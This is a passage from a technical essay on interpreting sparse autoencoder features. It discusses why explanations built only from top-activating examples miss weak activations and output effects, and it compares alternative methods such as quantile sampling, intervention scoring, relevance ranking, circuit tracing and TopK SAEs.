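The buffer and food features need opposite kinds of examples, so a good sample should include both strong and typical activations. Bricken and colleagues gave their explainer 49 examples, combining the strongest activations with examples from lower bands, random text, and passages in which the top-activating tokens appear in other contexts. This last group helps prevent explanations that are too broad. If a feature fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers, seeing "bank" in a passage about loans should stop the explainer from describing the feature as "the word 'bank'".

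*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a simpler mix, up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile, which would probably help with both of Paulo and colleagues' cases. The top examples would show the food theme clearly, and the others would have a good chance of including "Buffy". But the mix has no non-activating text, so it cannot correct an explanation that is too broad. The examples also need labels showing which are top examples and which quartile the others came from. Otherwise, if a theme fills a third of the examples, the explainer may treat it as a third of the feature's activity.

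Sampling at random from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations avoids filling the list with near-identical passages from the very top. But if the feature fires often, all the examples are still strong activations.

Another option is to write a separate explanation for each range of activation. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, describes a method for vision neurons that uses five ranges. This approach would suit a unit like the chess feature, whose weak activations are mostly about something else. The evidence so far is discouraging, though. In an automated comparison on one image classifier, the new method used five explanations per neuron, with three concepts in each, and reached a correlation of 0.15 with the neurons' activations. The older method it extends, which describes only the highest activations,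 reached 0.14 with three concepts in total.

No published experiment seems to compare all these remedies on the same features. Paulo and colleagues' results support including typical activations, but they don't show which mixture is best.

### Practice in 2026

Researchers still disagree about which examples to use, and sometimes about which ones others have used. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes Bricken and colleagues' method as summarising top-activating examples, although their prompt also included other examples. It proposes to avoid the choice by translating a feature's direction into words, without collecting examples for each feature.

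Other papers use only top-activating examples. In July, van der Ben and colleagues based their explanations on the ten strongest examples. *ScopeSAE* (2026), from October, uses GPT-4o to describe a feature and score its interpretability from its top-activating contexts. Because this score involves no test on weaker activations, it can't reveal tail bias.

Broader sampling is also common. Zhang and Wang contrast EleutherAI's use of deciles with N2G, an older method that uses up to 16 random nonzero activations. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tool for finding bad explanations, takes five examples from each of four quantile groups. It has three language models explain each feature and treats agreement between them as a sign of reliability. This can catch one model's mistake, but if all three were given only top examples, they could easily agree on the same narrow explanation.

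These differences make scores hard to compare between papers. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the corpus, the draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of explanations, and found that these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small model, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance. If someone picks features for their high scores, those scores may therefore be mostly due to which examples happened to be drawn.

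## Whether the strongest activations matter most for the model's output

The main defence of top-k examples is that strong activations change the model's output most. Bricken and colleagues make this argument about their Arabic feature. It has three steps:

1. When a feature fires, it adds its activation times a fixed direction to the model's internal activity.
2. A larger activation therefore changes the model's output more.
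3. What a feature means at large activations therefore matters most.

Step 1 follows from the design of an SAE. Step 2 depends on what lies between the feature and the output. A language model finishes by computing a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converting the logits into probabilities. In a one-layer model like the one in Bricken and colleagues' study, a feature's contribution reaches the logits through fixed weights, so doubling the activation almost exactly doubles the feature's effect on every logit. The doubling isn't exact because the model also applies layer normalisation, a rescaling step that depends on everything else active on the token.

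In a deeper model, later layers can amplify a feature's contribution or cancel it. Bricken and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive argument for such models. They rely partly on conjectures, such as that large networks contain many roughly linear paths, and partly on small enough changes having roughly proportional effects. The second point doesn't help much, because the defence is about large activations.

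They also tested the Arabic feature by ablation, setting its activation to zero to see how the predictions changed. They tested two levels of activation, one about half the other. The feature improved the model's predictions of Arabic text at both levels, and by more at the higher one. But neither level was close to zero, where the feature fires mostly on other text.

The effect on the probabilities isn't proportional to the activation, even when the effect on the logits is. Raising a token's logit by 2 takes its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% to only 99.9%. A strong activation can therefore change the prediction less than a weak one if the token it promotes is already very likely.

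### Few strong activations and many weak ones

Step 3 has a bigger problem: it infers the importance of a whole range of activations from the effect of one, but weak activations are usually far more numerous. Bricken and colleagues account for this with an "expected value plot", taken from earlier work by Cammarata and colleagues. It starts from an ordinary histogram, which counts the activations in each band, and multiplies each count by the size of the activations, so 100 activations of 1 look as large as 10 activations of 10. On this plot, most of the Arabic feature's total came from Arabic text.

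The invented chess feature does less well. The table shows how much each band contributes to the feature's total effect under two assumptions.

| Activation | Share of activations | Share of effect, if proportional to activation | Share of effect, if proportional to its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 80% | 51% | 20% |
| 2.5 to 5 | 15% | 29% | 33% |
| 5 to 7.5 | 4.8% | 19% | 43% |
| 7.5 to 10 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4% |

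An expected value plot would show the third column. The last column may be more accurate if "effect" means how far the whole set of next-token probabilities shifts. The usual measure of that shift, the KL divergence, grows with the square of the change in the logits when the change is small.

If the effect on the output is proportional to activation, half of it comes from the band where the "chess" label is wrong nine times in ten, and the label fits 37% of the total effect. If the effect is proportional to the square of activation, the label fits 61%. Weighting by effect therefore makes the label look better, as the defence predicts, but the top 20 activations account for at most 4% of the effect in either case. Effect size is a good reason to give strong activations more weight, but it doesn't justify looking only at them.

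### Ablating neurons in an image classifier

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how a neuron's effect is spread across inputs. They ablated the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and recorded how its accuracy and loss (a measure of error) changed on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. A neuron's impact on one image is

impact = ½ × (accuracy gained ÷ total accuracy − loss added ÷ total loss)

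where the gains and losses compare the network with and without the neuron. They ignored the sign of each impact, ranked the images by activation and calculated what share of the total came from the top of the ranking. The table splits their averages over all layers into separate groups of images.

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of images | Share of impact | Impact per image (average = 1) |
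|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| Rest of the top 100 | 0.17% | 1.3% | 7.4 |
| Rest of the top 2% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| Rest of the top 10% | 8% | 21% | 2.7 |
| Rest of the top half | 40% | 46% | 1.2 |
| Bottom half | 50% | 23% | 0.5 |

Step 2 of the defence holds here on average, since an image in the top 15 has almost nine times the impact of a typical one, but Step 3 fails because those 15 images together account for only about 0.25% of the impact. MILAN, an established method for labelling vision neurons, also uses the top 15 images.

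The top tenth of images accounts for 31% of a neuron's impact overall, and for 39% in the last block of layers, where neurons respond to the most complex patterns. Oikarinen and Weng write that the impact is spread "quite evenly" across inputs, but this is close to true only in the first layer, where the top tenth accounts for 12%.

The method probably makes the impact look more evenly spread across images than it is. It ignores the sign of each change, so small random changes in either direction add up instead of cancelling out. Setting a neuron to zero can also be a large change on an ordinary image if the neuron's usual activation is well above zero. Replacing the activation with its average would shift more of the measured impact to images with unusual activations, including the strongest.

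One neuron in the last block activates most strongly on snow and skiing, and more weakly on dog-like animals. Labels based on its top images mention only the snow. Oikarinen and Weng instead use a linear explanation, which predicts the neuron's activation from a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, with the weights fitted to the whole range of activations.

To test the explanations, researchers replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed on each image. A score of 1 means the loss didn't change, and a score of 0 means the prediction did no better than the neuron's average activation. The best older method, which uses the top 100 images, scored 0.02. Linear explanations, which cover the full range of activations, scored 0.07, more than three times as high, but they still left most of what these neurons do unexplained.

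The percentages in the table cannot apply to SAE features. Ablating a feature changes nothing on tokens where it is already zero, so all of its impact comes from the small share of tokens on which it fires. Among those tokens, the same pattern might still hold, with each strong activation having a large effect and the weak ones having a large effect in total. If so, a top-20 list would miss most of the impact of any feature that fires thousands of times. Oikarinen and Weng suggest applying their method to SAEs but did not try it, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent table for SAE features.

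### What activates a unit and what the unit does

The defence also holds only if the text on which a feature fires most strongly shows what the feature does. An accurate description of a feature's inputs can still leave out its effect on the model's output. Reading weaker examples as well doesn't fix this, because they also show only inputs.

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, and those passages share no simple pattern. The explanation of its inputs scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing scores about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues call features like this "output features".

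To score output features, they introduced a test called intervention scoring:

1. A language model sees which next tokens become more likely when the researchers amplify the feature, and it writes an explanation such as "numbers".
2. The model under study continues 30 prompts, once normally and once with the feature amplified.
3. A scorer measures how much more probable the explanation is after the amplified text than after the normal text.

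Strong amplification can make any feature look easy to interpret, because the model then produces the same few tokens whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore tuned the amplification for each feature until the next-token probabilities shifted by a fixed KL divergence, to within about 10%. They also drew prompts equally from five levels of activation, so the test doesn't depend on top examples.

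In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which measure how well an explanation identifies the tokens that activate a feature. Early layers showed little correlation because few features there had a clear effect on the output. The last layer also showed little correlation, but the researchers could not identify why. A fuzzing score is therefore almost no guide to whether a feature's effects are interpretable, though the weak correlation doesn't mean that features with clear inputs have unclear effects.

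#### Confident explanations with little causal force

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, sampled from those with scores of at least 0.8. On test sentences built for each explanation, average coverage was 50% and average sensitivity was 64%.

Huang and colleagues then checked whether the neurons affect how the model uses a concept. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran swaps like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, on increasingly large groups of neurons. Groups chosen by their explanations and scores did about as well as random groups on most tasks. Only the neurons labelled as responding to numbers did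 better than chance. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected.

A third method worked far better. It chose neurons with high activations on words for the concept and low activations on the other words in the test. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Activations therefore contained information about what neurons do, but explanations written from a few top excerpts had lost much of it. The comparison somewhat favors the third method, because it used the test inputs themselves.

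#### Describing features by their outputs

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that whether a feature reflects the input or the output depends largely on its layer. For each of 6,800 features in two sizes of Gemma 2, they listed the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would promote if it fed straight into the logits. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how probable the listed tokens become when the researchers amplify the feature after a neutral prompt.

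Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have the reverse. Few scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it either did nothing useful or made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero, yet amplifying it made the model write about hair. A label based on the tokens that activate this feature would probably not mention hair.

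This matters for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push the model towards a topic. Arad and colleagues dropped features with low output scores, which raised the average score on AxBench, a steering benchmark, from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about another common method, which picks the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour. Across several tasks, those features were not the most effective for steering that behaviour.

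Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of evidence for labelling a feature: examples, mostly top-activating ones; the tokens that the feature's direction promotes; and the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers amplified the feature on 32 random prompts.

Each description was scored on two tests. In the input test, a language model used the description to write sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that should not, and the description passed if the first set had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge used the description to pick which of three sets of text came from amplifying the feature, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On SAE features from Gemma 2's residual stream, descriptions based on top examples passed the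 output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% and 55% for the two output-based methods. Top examples did better on the input test, and combining all three sources beat each single source on both tests.

The best description of a feature sometimes needed to cover both its inputs and its outputs. One feature fires mainly on text about business competition and promotes words about war, a combination that fits trade wars and bidding wars. In a sample of 100 features, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. In the rest, one description was more general than the other or the two were complementary. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

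Output-based descriptions also have limitations. They can only cover what the model's vocabulary can express, so they are poorly suited to features such as one that tracks position in a text. Amplifying a feature shows what it can do at high activations, which may differ from what it does at the weak activations that make up most of its activity.

### Choosing examples by relevance

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) argue that the inputs that activate a unit most strongly are not always the ones on which it is most useful to the model. Their method starts from one output, such as the class "dog", and works backwards through the network, dividing the credit for that output among the units in each layer. A unit's share is its relevance. As examples for a unit, they show the images on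 which its relevance is highest instead of those on which its activation is highest.

This gives a separate set of examples for each output. For one unit in an image classifier, the images most relevant to "dog" show fur. The images for another class might differ, which would reveal a second use of the unit that a single top-k list could miss.

Ranking examples by relevance avoids the assumption that a strong activation has a strong effect. It doesn't correct tail bias, because it still selects only the highest-ranked examples. Drawing examples with probability proportional to their relevance would be better for judging a unit's total effect. If the chess feature's effect were proportional to its activation, 40 examples drawn this way would include about 21 from the lowest band and, on average, less than one from the highest.

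### Reading weights and circuits

*Circuit Insights* proposes two methods that rely less on activations. Both use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations. This makes it easier to trace how one feature influences another.

WeightLens multiplies a feature's input weights by the model's representation of each token and by the output directions of earlier features. It keeps only unusually strong connections, then runs the resulting tokens through the model to check that they activate the feature. It doesn't need a corpus, so the choice of examples cannot bias the result. But the method works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It produced validated descriptions for 59% of features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma 2 and 25% in Llama 3.2.

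CircuitLens handles features that depend on context. For each example, it finds the earlier tokens that contributed most to the activation and hides the rest. It also traces which of the next 15 generated tokens the feature helped produce. One feature in layer 21 fires on "on" and on certain verbs, but its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". This effect would not have been visible from the activating tokens alone.

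CircuitLens normally samples from the whole activation range, which the researchers believe gives a more faithful picture. Their results don't settle whether it does. The best descriptions came from a version that used top examples, but it drew them from a corpus almost a hundred times larger. Descriptions from every method also poorly predicted what happens when someone amplifies the feature. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, since other features can often have the same effect.

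### Setting weak activations to zero

If weak activations are mostly noise, an SAE could remove them. Some SAEs give each feature a threshold and set any activation below it to zero. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) instead uses a TopK SAE, which keeps the k features with the largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. A weak activation can therefore survive on a token where few other features are active.

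There is good evidence that TopK SAEs reproduce a model's internal activity more accurately than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features. They also damaged the model's predictions less when Gao and colleagues replaced the original activity with the reconstruction. SAEs with thresholds did better than ordinary ones, but not as well as TopK.

Labels fitted TopK SAEs better too. Gao and colleagues described features with N2G, which writes explanations as short token patterns. These explanations had more than 1.5 times as much coverage for TopK SAEs as for ordinary ones of the same size and similar sparsity, and only slightly lower sensitivity. But Gao and colleagues also report that many randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, don't fit a single meaning. Thresholds don't solve the problem either, since Paulo and colleagues found that explanations fitted weak activations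 worse than strong ones in the public SAEs for Gemma 2, which already have thresholds.

Good reconstruction is limited evidence that weak activations don't matter, because the usual measure, squared error, gives small activations little weight. Removing the chess feature's lowest band would delete 51% of its summed activation but only 20% of its summed squares. The effect on the model's predictions is a better test, and it can be large. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstruction from their largest SAE into GPT-4, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That loss comes from everything the SAE fails to capture, so it doesn't isolate the effect of weak activations. A TopK SAE also learns its own features, so its success doesn't show that one could delete weak activations from an existing SAE without harm.

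Weak activations could also matter in particular cases even if they matter little on average. Suppose a model has to choose between "Tuesday" and "Thursday". A strongly active weekday feature that adds 5 to both logits doesn't affect the choice between them. A weak feature that adds 0.5 to "Thursday" alone multiplies the odds of "Thursday" over "Tuesday" by about 1.65. If such close choices are rare, they will barely affect the average loss over a corpus. A better test would be to delete the weak activations and examine the individual predictions that change most.
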